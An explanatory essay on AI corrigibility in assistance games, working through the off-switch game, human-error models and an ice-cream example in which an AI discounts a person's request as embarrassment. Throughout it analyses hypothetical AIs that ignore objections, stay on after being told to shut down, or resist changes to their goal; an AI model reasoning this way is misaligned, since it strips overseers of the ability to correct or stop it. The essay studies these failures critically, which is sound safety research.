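# Whether an AI that is sure it knows what people want can still be corrected

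## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

In AI safety research, an AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction from people, including being shut down, and does not resist it. A correction is anything a person says or does to change what the AI is doing or what it believes people want. One well-known approach to building a corrigible system gives it the goal of satisfying human preferences but leaves it unsure what those preferences are, so that it has a reason to listen. The approach depends on this uncertainty, because an AI that is wrong but very sure about what someone wants may dismiss the person's protest as human error and carry on.

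The AI safety researcher Adam Gleave gave a small example of this in a comment under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), a post he wrote with Rachel Freedman. An AI is sure that you love vanilla ice cream, but you ask it for chocolate. This does not change its mind, because it already has an explanation for your request. It thinks you may have a bias against admitting to plain tastes, which would lead you to ask for chocolate even though you love vanilla. Gleave adds that the same words might have convinced the AI if it had been uncertain.

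The AI in this story heard the request correctly and is trying to give you the ice cream you like best. Its reasoning may even be valid, given what it believes. The wrong ice cream does little harm, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the stakes, so the AI would reason the same way if you had asked it to stop what it was doing and switch itself off.

### Beliefs about what a person wants

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for a particular person. If your utility function gives chocolate a higher number than vanilla, you prefer chocolate. People don't literally have such a rule in their heads. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes utility functions as a useful fiction, and most of the theory on this subject is built on the assumption that people have them.

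An AI that does not know someone's utility function can still assign probabilities to several hypotheses about it. Its probabilities before it sees a piece of evidence are its prior, and its probabilities afterwards are its posterior. In the essay's example, an AI thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and gives each theory a probability of one third. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts "no" and lunges for the off switch.

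How far should the AI move? That depends on how likely it thinks such an outburst would be under each theory. Its assumption about this is its human model: how likely a person is to say or do each thing, given what the person wants. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, combines the two:

$$P(\text{want} \mid \text{words}) \propto P(\text{words} \mid \text{want}) \times P(\text{want})$$

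The last term is the prior, the middle term is the human model, and the result is the posterior after the AI rescales the numbers to add up to one. Suppose that in the AI's human model, people always object to what they don't want and never to what they do want. After one shout, the theory that people want blue paperclips gets 1/3 × 0 = 0. The other two theories get 1/3 × 1 each, which rescales to one half each.

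Real people sometimes speak or act against their own preferences, so a sensible human model has to include a bias model, which specifies when they do. The essay's author, for example, mentions having spent the day writing and rewriting the piece while frowning and sometimes cursing the keyboard. An AI with no bias model would have to conclude that the author likes spending a day this way.

But a bias model also weakens an objection as evidence. Say the AI thinks a person who wants blue paperclips would still panic and shout half of the time. The blue theory gets 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the others still get 1/3 each. After rescaling, the probability of blue paperclips has fallen from 1/3 to 1/5, a smaller drop than before. Gleave's ice-cream AI does the same calculation, but starts from much more lopsided probabilities.

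The trouble comes from misspecification, not from using a bias model. An AI is misspecified when its assumptions are faulty, so that the truth is missing from the hypotheses it considers or they describe it wrongly. In another comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a reader argues that things are still mostly fine when the human is irrational, so long as the AI knows exactly in which way and its prior leaves enough room for the person's real values. The ice-cream AI could be misspecified in two places. It may have started out far too sure about vanilla, or it may wrongly believe you are embarrassed about having plain tastes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also distinguishes between a wrong prior over a person's values and a wrong prior over the person's rationality, and credits the underlying criticism to Carey. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey argued that a system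 which infers preferences in this Bayesian way may ignore corrective feedback if its code contains an error.

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities roughly match how often it is right. When a calibrated AI is 99% sure what somebody wants, it is wrong about 1 time in 100. An AI that is wrong 20 times in 100 at that level of confidence is badly overconfident. Calibration is measured over many judgements, and even a calibrated AI will occasionally be very sure what one person wants and be mistaken. One serving of the wrong ice cream is therefore not enough to tell whether the AI that chose it is overconfident in general.

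### Assistance games and Russell's proposal

The approach Gleave was commenting on uses a formal model called an assistance game. A human and an AI play to maximize the same utility function, which represents what the human wants and which only the human knows. The AI has to work it out from what the human does and says, and it can ask questions. The human can also choose actions that inform the AI. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) places assistance games in a class already known to game theorists, games of incomplete information with a common payoff. It also reports an argument by Shah and colleagues that this set-up improves on methods that first learn a reward from people and then pursue it. In an assistance game the AI learns and acts under a single policy, so teaching and asking questions emerge as useful moves.

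Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed the version of this idea that AI safety researchers took up, and called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for actions that serve a given goal. Freedman and Gleave explain that researchers later preferred the name "assistance game" because "cooperative" already had another meaning in game theory. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Fern and colleagues arrived at the idea independently. In 2014 they described an assistant that must help someone whose actions are visible but whose goal is hidden. They also proved that choosing the assistant's best action is PSPACE-complete even when the result of every action is certain, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for doing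 it.

Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, has turned the idea into a general proposal that machines should be built to aim at what people want while being uncertain what that is. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares this to telling an AI that your utility function is written on a piece of paper in a sealed envelope, which it may not open, and that its job is to maximise whatever the paper says. If the AI is making paperclips and you tell it that paperclips are not what is on the paper, it has a reason to stop.

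The essay also gives a domestic case. A babysitting robot has the fixed instruction to take the children to the park on Saturdays. This Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother is barricading the door and screaming at the robot not to go. A robot with the fixed instruction pushes on. A robot in an assistance game takes the barricade as evidence about what the mother wants, and stays at home. (Give that second robot a firm belief that mothers panic about nothing, though, and the barricade will tell it much less.)

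In an exchange with the essay's author, Russell described the AI as starting from a weak prior, one that commits it to very little, and converging gradually as evidence comes in. While it still has something to learn, it acts cautiously, asks permission and observes more. The essay's main objection is that this moves the difficulty up a level. Designers no longer have to specify human preferences correctly the first time, but they do have to specify correct rules for inferring those preferences from behaviour. Russell replied that by this reasoning all of computer science merely moves difficulties up a level. Someone who cannot guess the square root of a trillion-digit number can still write down a procedure for finding it and prove that the procedure works.

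The reply is good but incomplete. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the main critic in the exchange, agreed that having the AI learn preferences is progress towards an AI that wants the right things, but denied that it makes the AI easier to stop if the learning rule goes wrong. Nobody has a proof for the rules of inference like the one for square roots. The definition of an assistance game requires the AI to have a prior and a model of the human, but it does not supply correct ones.

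Assistance games are also mostly theoretical. Current AI systems are built with deep learning, which gradually adjusts a large network towards behaviour that scores well. According to the essay, this process has no natural place to insert "be uncertain about what people want". Russell accepts the point for systems built purely by deep learning, but notes that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people program directly.

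### An AI that does not care, and an AI that has it wrong

Popular accounts of dangerous AI usually feature a machine that pursues its own goal regardless of what people want. The standard example is a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. If its makers decide they want staples instead, it will not cooperate with being changed, because it would then make fewer paperclips. It will also avoid being shut down because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Almost any goal is easier to achieve while switched on.

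Evidence about human preferences cannot change this machine's goal, because it scores actions only by how many paperclips it expects them to produce. Even if you completely convinced it that everyone on Earth hates paperclips, that fact would be useful to it mainly for predicting who will try to switch it off.

The AI in an assistance game scores an action differently. It considers each utility function the person might have, asks how good the action would be by that function, and weights the answer by the probability it gives to that function:

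$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i P(U_i)\, U_i(a)$$

This kind of AI scores actions partly by its beliefs about the person, so a large enough change in its probabilities changes which action scores highest. If it ignores an objection, that is because the objection changed its probabilities too little or not at all, which is the failure in the ice-cream case. The rest of the discussion is about this kind of AI.

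The line between the two kinds is less sharp than it looks. The Astral Codex Ten essay imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. If people tell it that the colour is red, it will switch from blue to red at once, but if they tell it that nobody wants the paperclips, it will keep making them. It accepts correction about the colour but otherwise behaves like the plain paperclip machine.

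Russell thought the example unfair because the AI would need a prior that gave zero probability to everything except people wanting the universe full of paperclips in one of three colours, and no sensible designer would choose that. Yudkowsky's worry does not depend on a designer choosing such a prior. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to state will settle on something far from what people value once the AI has gathered all the evidence it finds worth gathering. The essay does not judge between them, but it concludes that Yudkowsky's case holds if the AI could end up with a picture of human preferences that is wrong and beyond correction, and that Russell's holds otherwise.

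So when someone says "stop", a mistaken AI that is completely certain acts just like an AI that never cared. If the mistaken AI is less than completely certain, the person's words can still change its decisions, so the two can behave differently. They also need different repairs, because the paperclip machine needs a new goal, while the ice-cream AI already has a good goal and needs its prior or its human model fixed.

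### Two ways to correct it

Suppose the AI is trying to do what you want and is sure it knows what that is, but is wrong. You could try to change its mind by saying or doing something it counts as evidence. Its probabilities shift, and it now brings chocolate because it believes you like chocolate. Russell's proposal relies on this kind of correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, applies it to shutdown in a one-round assistance game where the AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The AI has a reason to let the human decide because it knows its estimate of the action's utility may be wrong.

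This way of correcting an AI works only if an objection shifts the AI's beliefs enough to change what it does. At the least, the AI must assign some probability to the truth, and under its model of people, the objection must be more likely if the AI is wrong than if it is right. For example, an AI that thinks vanilla lovers ask for chocolate exactly as often as chocolate lovers do will learn nothing from a request for chocolate, however often you repeat it.

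The alternative is for the AI to comply without changing its beliefs. It still believes that you love vanilla, but it brings the chocolate because you said so. *The Off-Switch Game* contrasts its method with 2015 work by Soares and colleagues, who sought a way to adjust an AI's utility function to make it indifferent to being switched off. An indifferent AI doesn't need to doubt itself, because its willingness to stop doesn't depend on what it thinks of your reasons. *The Oversight Game* describes a 2025 framework by Nayebi that meets formal criteria for corrigibility without any uncertainty about preferences. The design in *The Oversight Game* also doesn't require the AI to learn what the human wants.

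The question is whether designers can give an AI a reason to comply that doesn't depend on its estimate of what you want, and whether that reason will hold when the AI is sure that complying is a mistake. Even if it does hold, it would have drawbacks. An AI that stops whenever someone tells it to will also stop when the person is confused and the AI is right. And an AI that gives you chocolate while still believing you want vanilla has not learned anything about you, so it may well choose vanilla again the next time nobody is there to object.

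## Why an uncertain AI lets people stop it

The off-switch game lets us calculate when an AI has a reason to accept correction. Suppose the AI is a robot gardener that is considering felling the pear tree outside your kitchen. Let U be how good felling the tree would be for you. U is positive if you would enjoy the extra light more than you would miss the tree, and negative otherwise. You know U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

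The robot moves first and has three options. It can fell the tree without giving you a chance to prevent it, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell you its plan and wait. You then either let it go ahead, which is worth U, or switch it off, which is worth 0. As in any assistance game, you and the robot get the same payoff. *The Off-Switch Game* counts any way of bypassing you as the first option, whether the robot disables a physical switch or starts sawing while you are out.

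Waiting can only lead to results that the robot could have brought about by itself, so it isn't obvious why it should bother. The reason is that your answer depends on U, which the robot can't see. Let π(U) be the probability that you let the robot go ahead when the felling is worth U. The robot's incentive to defer is then

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

where E is the average over everything the robot thinks U might be. The first term is what the robot expects from waiting. The second is the better of the two things it can do alone, which are to act and to switch itself off. The robot waits if Δ is positive.

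The robot gains from waiting only because your answer depends on U. If lightning operated the switch instead, with some fixed probability, waiting would give the robot a weighted average of E[U] and 0. That can't be larger than the larger of the two, so the robot would gain nothing. For a similar reason, a lot of AI research can ignore uncertainty about goals. A machine that can't learn anything more about its goal behaves the same if you replace all its guesses with their average. But a machine can learn more about its goal when somebody who knows U controls its off switch.

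### When deferring pays

Suppose first that you are rational in the sense that you let the robot go ahead when U is zero or more and stop it when U is negative. Theorem 1 of the paper proves that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot gives any probability at all to the felling being good and any to its being bad. If you let it go ahead, the felling must be good for you, and if you stop it, you have saved it from doing something bad. The incentive comes to

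$$\Delta = \min\{E[U \mid U>0]\,\Pr(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,\Pr(U<0)\}$$

The first quantity in the braces is the expected benefit of your permission, which matters if the robot would otherwise switch itself off. The second is the expected harm that your veto prevents, which matters if the robot would otherwise fell the tree.

Even an extremely confident robot has some incentive to defer, but the incentive shrinks quickly as its confidence grows. Suppose its beliefs about U form a bell curve with an average of 1. If the standard deviation is also 1, deferring to a rational human gains it about 0.083. Halving the standard deviation reduces the gain to about 0.004, and halving it again reduces the gain to about 0.000002, which is still positive but too small to hold up under real conditions.

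The paper compares Theorem 1 to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has a negative expected value. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objects that an uncertain AI might still not defer, because it might not value learning or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. The second possibility matters more for the ice-cream AI, which thinks your request reflects your embarrassment and so has much less reason to wait for it.

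At the other extreme is a robot that is completely certain of U. If it thinks you might answer wrongly, deferring has a cost and no benefit:

$$\Delta = -|U| \times \Pr(\text{human error})$$

This is Corollary 1. (The paper prints the formula with its two cases swapped, but the corollary needs them in the order given here.) A robot that is certain what you want is willing to defer only if it believes you never err. Even then it is indifferent between deferring and deciding for itself, because it is already sure what you will answer. The paper calls this unsurprising, since a robot that knows exactly what you want should try to protect you from your own mistakes. But the calculation uses the U that the robot believes in, so it gives the same answer whether or not the robot is right.

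Most cases lie between these extremes, with a robot that has some doubts and a human who makes some mistakes. Theorem 2 covers them for a robot whose beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here C is the event that you overrule the robot's best guess, and |μ|, the size of the mean, is how much the robot expects to lose if you do so for no good reason. The term |μ|Pr(C) is therefore the expected loss from your overruling the robot if you did it at random. The other term is the value of your judgement, which is π′ multiplied by σ², the robot's remaining uncertainty. π′ is how steeply your chance of saying yes rises as the action gets better for you, so it is large when your answers follow U closely. Because it is multiplied by σ², even good judgement is worth little to a robot that is already nearly certain.

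The proof uses the fact that if U follows a bell curve, the average of U times any smooth function of U equals the product of their averages plus σ² times the function's average slope. The first term of Δ is therefore μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, the robot's alternative is to act, and subtracting μ leaves −μ(1 − E[π]), which is −μ times the chance that you stop it. If μ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, so μE[π] remains, which is −|μ| times the chance that you tell it to go ahead. In both cases, the term added to σ²E[π′] is −|μ|Pr(C).

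The paper then needs a model of how people err. It uses a "noisily rational" human, who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

The person hardly ever errs when β is close to zero, and approves or rejects actions with nearly equal probability when β is very large. At β = 1, they would approve an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 5 more than 99% of the time. For such a person, the average slope E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. It is small if the person is very erratic, but also if they are very predictable, like someone who always presses the switch, from whom a robot learns nothing.

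The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely. Something might be wrong with its driving, but the toddler could hardly work out what, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. The paper adds that this argument rests on the toddler's limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

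Few people would want the car to defer to a toddler. But the formula's result depends on how certain the robot is and how good it thinks the person's judgement is, not on whether the passenger really is a toddler. The result is therefore the same for a car that is right about a two-year-old and a car that has badly misjudged an adult.

### How much error a confident robot tolerates

Go back to the pear tree with some definite numbers. Say felling it is worth +1 if you want the light and −10 if you love the tree, and the robot is 99% sure that you want the light. Acting alone is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89. The robot also thinks you give the wrong answer at a rate e, whichever answer is right. You might refuse out of nostalgia, or agree without listening. Waiting is then worth

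$$0.99(1-e) - 0.01 \times 10 \times e = 0.99 - 1.09e$$

Waiting is worth more than 0.89 only if e is below 0.10/1.09, or about 9.2%. If the robot is only 90% sure, acting is worth 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10, so the robot's best option on its own is to switch itself off, which is worth 0. Waiting is then worth 0.90 − 1.90e, which stays above zero until e reaches about 47%.

| Robot's confidence that felling is good | Best result without asking | Error rate below which it asks |
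|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 (switches itself off) | 47% |
| 95% | 0.45 (fells the tree) | 34% |
| 99% | 0.89 (fells the tree) | 9.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.989 (fells the tree) | 1.0% |
| 100% | 1 (fells the tree) | none |

Confidence by itself does not stop the robot from deferring. At 99.9% it still asks anyone it considers infallible, and a belief in human error doesn't stop it either, since at 90% it will ask somebody who is wrong nearly half of the time. Deference fails when the robot is confident and also believes that people err. Very little of that belief is needed at high levels of confidence, because past 99% each further nine cuts the tolerable error rate by roughly a factor of ten. (Designers can't just make the robot as unsure as possible, because the paper also finds that too much uncertainty makes it ineffective.)

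How readily the robot defers also depends on the stakes. If felling a tree you love were worth −1 instead of −10, the robot that is 99% sure would ask only if it thought you erred less than 1% of the time. It defers more readily in the table partly because it counts a mistake as ten times worse than a missed opportunity. An AI that underestimates the possible harm is harder to stop, even if its probabilities are accurate.

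Now suppose you come out of the house without being asked and shout "stop", and the robot thinks you err 5% of the time. Either you want the light and shouted by mistake, which has probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, or you love the tree and meant it, which has probability 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. Rescaling these so they add up to 1 gives an 84% chance that felling the tree is good for you. But the expected value of felling is now 0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 10, or about −0.8, so the robot stops even though it still thinks felling is probably good for you.

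If it thinks you err 20% of the time, the two explanations have probabilities of 0.198 and 0.008. The robot is now 96% sure that felling is good, which makes the felling worth about +0.57, and it would rather carry on. The point at which it stops paying attention to the shout is an error rate of 9.2%, exactly where it stopped being willing to ask. This is true in general, as a little algebra shows:

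$$E[U] - E[\pi(U)\,U] = E[(1-\pi(U))\,U] = \Pr(\text{stop}) \times E[U \mid \text{stop}]$$

The left side is what the robot gives up by asking instead of acting. The right side is positive exactly when the robot still expects felling the tree to be good after you have said stop. So if asking has no downside of its own and the robot would otherwise act, the robot that would not ask is also the one that would ignore your answer. Forcing it to ask would not solve the problem, because it would fell the tree even if you said stop.

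### Different kinds of human error

The example gives people a single error rate, but in practice somebody may object far too often and still catch every real disaster. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both the bell curve and the noisily rational human. They reduce the robot's decision to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the chance that the human judges correctly in each of those two cases. The robot prefers acting to asking when

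$$\Pr(\text{good}) \times \Pr(\text{wrong veto}) \times \text{gain} \;>\; \Pr(\text{bad}) \times \Pr(\text{right veto}) \times \text{loss}$$

This version corrects a misprint in the first term of the paper's inequality. The inequality means that the robot stops asking once it expects you to lose more from mistaken vetoes than you gain from correct ones.

For the robot that is 99% sure about the pear tree, a person who catches every bad felling keeps their veto as long as they object to fewer than about 10.1% of good ones. If they catch only half of the bad fellings, the limit drops to about 5%. The noisily rational human with β = 1 would allow a felling worth −10 less than once in ten thousand times, but would also veto about 27% of fellings worth +1. The robot therefore doesn't ask them, even though they would stop almost every disastrous felling, because they veto too many that have a small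 benefit.

Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any pattern of human error, which slightly overstates its scope. Their formula multiplies the average gain by the average chance of a correct answer. This is correct only if people err as often when the gain is large as when it is small, and likewise for losses. Noisily rational people err less often when more is at stake, so five numbers are not enough to describe them when the stakes vary. The pear-tree example avoids this problem because it has only one possible gain and one possible loss.

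To make the analysis fit standard game theory, Wängberg and colleagues treat a person who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function, and then tries to get the worst result for themselves. This is artificial as psychology, as critics have said, but it does no harm in a single decision with only two possible answers, because choosing the worse one by accident and choosing it on purpose look the same to the robot. It also shows that the robot may plan around a person's bad judgement as it would around an opponent, even though the two share a goal.

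### More rounds, longer plans and questions that cost something

In the one-round game, a robot that switches off gives up only the action it has just proposed. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds and gives the robot two possible actions. A person can tell the robot to shut down but can't force it to. Suppose the robot proposes felling a tree, and you tell it to shut down. It correctly concludes that felling is bad, but it has 99 rounds left, and you might want it to mow the lawn. If mowing is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 per round, staying on to ask about it is worth ½ × 99 = 49.5, against 0 for shutting down. So the robot stays on, though it doesn't fell the tree.

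Freedman and Gleave's proposed fix is to give you a third answer, "wait", which rejects the robot's proposal but leaves the robot on. You would then say "wait" if another action might be worthwhile and "off" only if none is. A robot that believes this has no reason to resist when you say "off".

The repair works if the robot trusts you to choose the right word. In this game, staying on and doing nothing does no harm, so shutting down is never better than idling. If the robot suspects even slightly that you said "off" when you should have said "wait", staying on becomes the better choice, because mowing might still turn out well.

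The original paper notes a related gap. In its one-round game, your decision is the only source of information about U. If the robot could find out what you want in another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself whether to act.

People also have more to judge in longer games. A robot in the 100-round game may propose a whole plan, with branches for each answer you might give, which is harder to evaluate than a single action. Freedman and Gleave imagine a person who approves good plans 90% of the time and mistakenly orders a shutdown the other 10%. If that person were also wrong about 10% of bad plans, the robot in the pear-tree example would already have stopped asking at 99% confidence. Small error rates on individual steps can add up to this. Suppose you misjudge each step of a plan 1% of the time, and a single misjudged step is enough to make your verdict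 wrong. The robot would ask you about a nine-step plan, which you would misjudge 8.6% of the time, but not about a ten-step plan, which you would misjudge 9.6% of the time.

One way round this is to approve only plans in which the robot checks with you before every small step, since people judge small steps more reliably. A reader commenting under the post disputes that small steps are easier to judge, because the individual bits sent over an internet connection are small, but no human could say whether sending them was safe. Someone replying to the comment agrees and adds that nobody knows how to choose the right size of step in general. "Make paperclips" counts as one action in the theory, but so could "build a paperclip factory" or "bend this piece of wire".

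Checking every step also takes up a lot of your time. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. It would do nothing you object to, but you would probably get rid of it within a week. If the robot takes your time into account, it does best to ask only when the answer is worth more than the time it takes. The pear-tree robot gains 0.10 by deferring to an infallible owner when it is 99% confident, but only 0.01 when it is 99.9% confident, so even a small deduction for the owner's time is enough to stop it asking.

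A robot that doesn't ask because asking takes too much time or effort is much less worrying than one that doesn't ask because people make mistakes. If the first robot trusts you completely, it will still stop when you run out and shout, because it then learns that U is negative without having to ask. If asking took no time or effort, a robot that refused to ask would also ignore the answer, but otherwise it might not. Freedman and Gleave similarly say that a robot that trusts you but finds asking too burdensome still values feedback and will shut down on command, so it is unclear whether to call it corrigible.

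They also suggest that many of the failures in their examples are mild. The robot that refuses to shut down after 1 round out of 100 waits and looks for more information instead of carrying out the proposal that prompted the order. They call such behaviour near-corrigible and think it might prevent the worst outcomes. This is reasonable for a robot that takes your veto as good evidence, but much less comforting for one that is 99% sure and thinks you err 20% of the time, because that robot would still prefer to do what you vetoed.

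### When the robot knows something you don't

All these failures depend on mistakes, costs or unfinished tasks. But Garber and colleagues show that an AI may rightly decline to ask even a perfectly rational person if each knows something the other doesn't. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether their operating system is old or new. The AI has code written for one of the two systems and knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. New code is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, where it crashes the computer.

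If the AI always asks, the person has to answer without knowing which code the AI has. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on the old system, so the person refuses, and +2 on the new system, so the person agrees. The overall average is then 1. The AI does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. When asked, the person can then refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, and the overall average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4.

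Garber and colleagues prove that two obvious remedies, giving the human more information and giving the AI less, can each make the best AI defer less often. But an AI that skips the question in the file example is not overconfident or dismissing anyone's objection. Skipping it even helps the person, because when the AI does ask, the person can tell that the code is new. From outside, though, it may be hard to tell whether an AI acts alone because this serves you better or because it has misjudged you.

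### A robot that learns your tastes from your choices

So far, the robot has started the game with its beliefs already formed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step where it forms them. In a signalling game, a player who knows something sends a message, and the other player acts on it. Here the message is a set of choices. In the paper's example, you compare pairs of risottos made with different amounts of butter and say which you prefer in each pair. The robot estimates your taste from these comparisons, comes up with a new recipe, and decides whether to use it at once, keep your usual recipe, or let you decide.

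You are boundedly rational, which here means that you can't reliably tell two similar risottos apart and may choose the worse one. These mistakes affect both the comparisons the robot learns from and the answer you give if it asks. This kind of error is more believable than that of the irrational humans in the 2017 model, who minimise their own utility. Benavoli and colleagues criticise the model for this, and because its robot never learns anything about what people prefer.

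Their main result agrees with the original paper. If you are rational, deferring to you is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. If you sometimes err, a robot with no uncertainty about what you want never defers to you. A robot with some uncertainty may defer, depending on how its uncertainty compares with your errors. Modelling uncertainty is therefore necessary to keep the robot under a fallible person's supervision, but not sufficient. If sending messages carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty won't defer even to somebody who never errs.

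One test of this idea used 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly generated taste and 30 noisy comparisons. One robot used only the most probable taste, as an ordinary neural network trained to give one best estimate would. Three others used different methods to track how uncertain the estimate was. The first robot never deferred, while the other three made broadly similar decisions to one another.

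The first robot's result in the simulation was almost inevitable, because a robot with one estimate and no doubts can't expect to gain by asking a person who makes mistakes. According to the paper, this result depends only on the robot acting as if it had no uncertainty, and it holds even if the estimate is wrong. Thirty comparisons from someone who can't always tell two risottos apart won't determine their taste exactly, so the robot never asks its owner even though it is sometimes wrong about what they like.

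*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) repeats the result for an AI that advises a shop on refunds, and concludes that designers should abandon models that give only point predictions. This advice is good but limited, because the theory in both papers assumes that the human and the robot agree on the prior from which the human's tastes are drawn, which the earlier paper acknowledges is unlikely to hold in practice. A robot could carefully track its uncertainty about how much butter you like and still assign zero probability to your hating risotto.

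## How a theory of human bias lets an AI discount an objection

How much a bias model weakens an objection depends on the numbers in it. Take the ice-cream AI from the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* and say it starts out 99% sure that you love vanilla, with the other 1% on chocolate. It assumes that chocolate lovers always ask for chocolate. It also assumes that 30% of vanilla lovers are embarrassed by their plain taste and always ask for chocolate too, while the other 70% ask for vanilla. You ask for chocolate:

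$$P(\text{vanilla} \mid \text{"chocolate"}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.3}{0.99 \times 0.3 + 0.01 \times 1} = \frac{0.297}{0.307} \approx 96.7\%$$

Your request raises the AI's estimate that you want chocolate by only about two percentage points, so it brings vanilla. You ask again, more firmly. The AI has already ruled out that you are a vanilla lover who would say so, and a vanilla lover too embarrassed to admit it would ask for chocolate again just as surely as a chocolate lover would. Asking again therefore doesn't change the AI's estimate, however many times you do it.

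Repeating the request would work if the AI explained the 30% differently. Suppose it thinks that any vanilla lover has a 30% chance of saying "chocolate" by mistake each time, independently of what they said before. Each request for chocolate then multiplies the odds on vanilla by 0.3. The odds start at 99 to 1 and fall to about 30 to 1, then 9 to 1, 2.7 to 1 and 0.8 to 1. After the fourth request, the AI thinks you probably like chocolate.

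| Requests for chocolate | Lasting embarrassment | Independent slips | 10% chance that it is lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 89.9% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 72.8% | 84.3% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 44.5% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 96.7% | 0.1% | 74.8% |

The last column shows the probability of vanilla for an AI that doesn't know which story is true and gives lasting embarrassment a 10% chance. The AI never concludes that chocolate is more likely, though an observer might expect it to eventually, since its probability of vanilla falls with every request. It thinks that 3% of vanilla lovers (a tenth of 30%) would keep asking for chocolate forever. Before any requests, the AI gave a probability of 0.99 × 0.03, or about 3%, to the person being one of them, which is three times what it gave to chocolate.

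### How confident is too confident

Let p be the AI's prior for vanilla and b the share of vanilla lovers with the lasting bias. However often you ask, the AI ends up at

$$P(\text{vanilla} \mid \text{requests}) = \frac{pb}{pb + (1-p)}$$

This is below one half only if pb is less than 1 − p, which means

$$p < \frac{1}{1+b}$$

For b = 0.3, the limit is about 77%. An AI that starts out 75% sure you want vanilla will bring you chocolate after one request, but an AI that starts out 80% sure never will. You can persuade an AI that starts out 99% sure only if it thinks that at most about 1% of vanilla lovers have the bias.

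The condition puts the turning point at one half because bringing the wrong flavour is equally bad either way. In the off-switch game, felling the pear tree when you didn't want it felled harmed you ten times as much as a good felling helped you. With those stakes, "stop" changes the robot's decision as long as pb is less than 10(1 − p). At 99% confidence, b can be as high as 10.1%, the same limit found earlier for someone who catches every bad felling but also objects to some good ones. Even with these stakes, a robot that is 99% sure would ignore "stop" from someone with a lasting bias of 30%.

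### Blaming the side assumption

This pattern is much older than AI. The psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, traces it to the philosophy of science, where a theory can't be tested on its own. To get a prediction from it, you also need side assumptions (he calls them auxiliary hypotheses), for example about how a telescope works. When the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but the failure doesn't show which.

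Probability theory divides the blame according to how strongly you believed each part. Gershman uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens for a theory h and a side assumption a, where the evidence d rules out only the combination of the two:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{1 - P(a \mid h)}{1 - P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}\,P(h)$$

Let h be "you love vanilla" and a be "you say what you like". The AI puts the probability of h at 0.99, and the probability of a given h at 0.7. After your request, the formula gives h a probability of 0.3/0.307 × 0.99, which is again 96.7%. Your request shows that h and a can't both be true, and because the AI was surer of h, it lowers its confidence in a much more.

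The AI did learn a lot from your request, but mostly about your embarrassment. The request raised its probability that you are an embarrassed vanilla lover from 29.7% to 96.7%.

Gershman stresses that such resistance to evidence need not come from faulty reasoning and sometimes leads to the truth. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune a year later. Le Verrier then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet he called Vulcan. But Vulcan doesn't exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit required replacing Newton's theory. The embarrassment about vanilla may likewise be real or not, and the AI's calculation looks the same either way.

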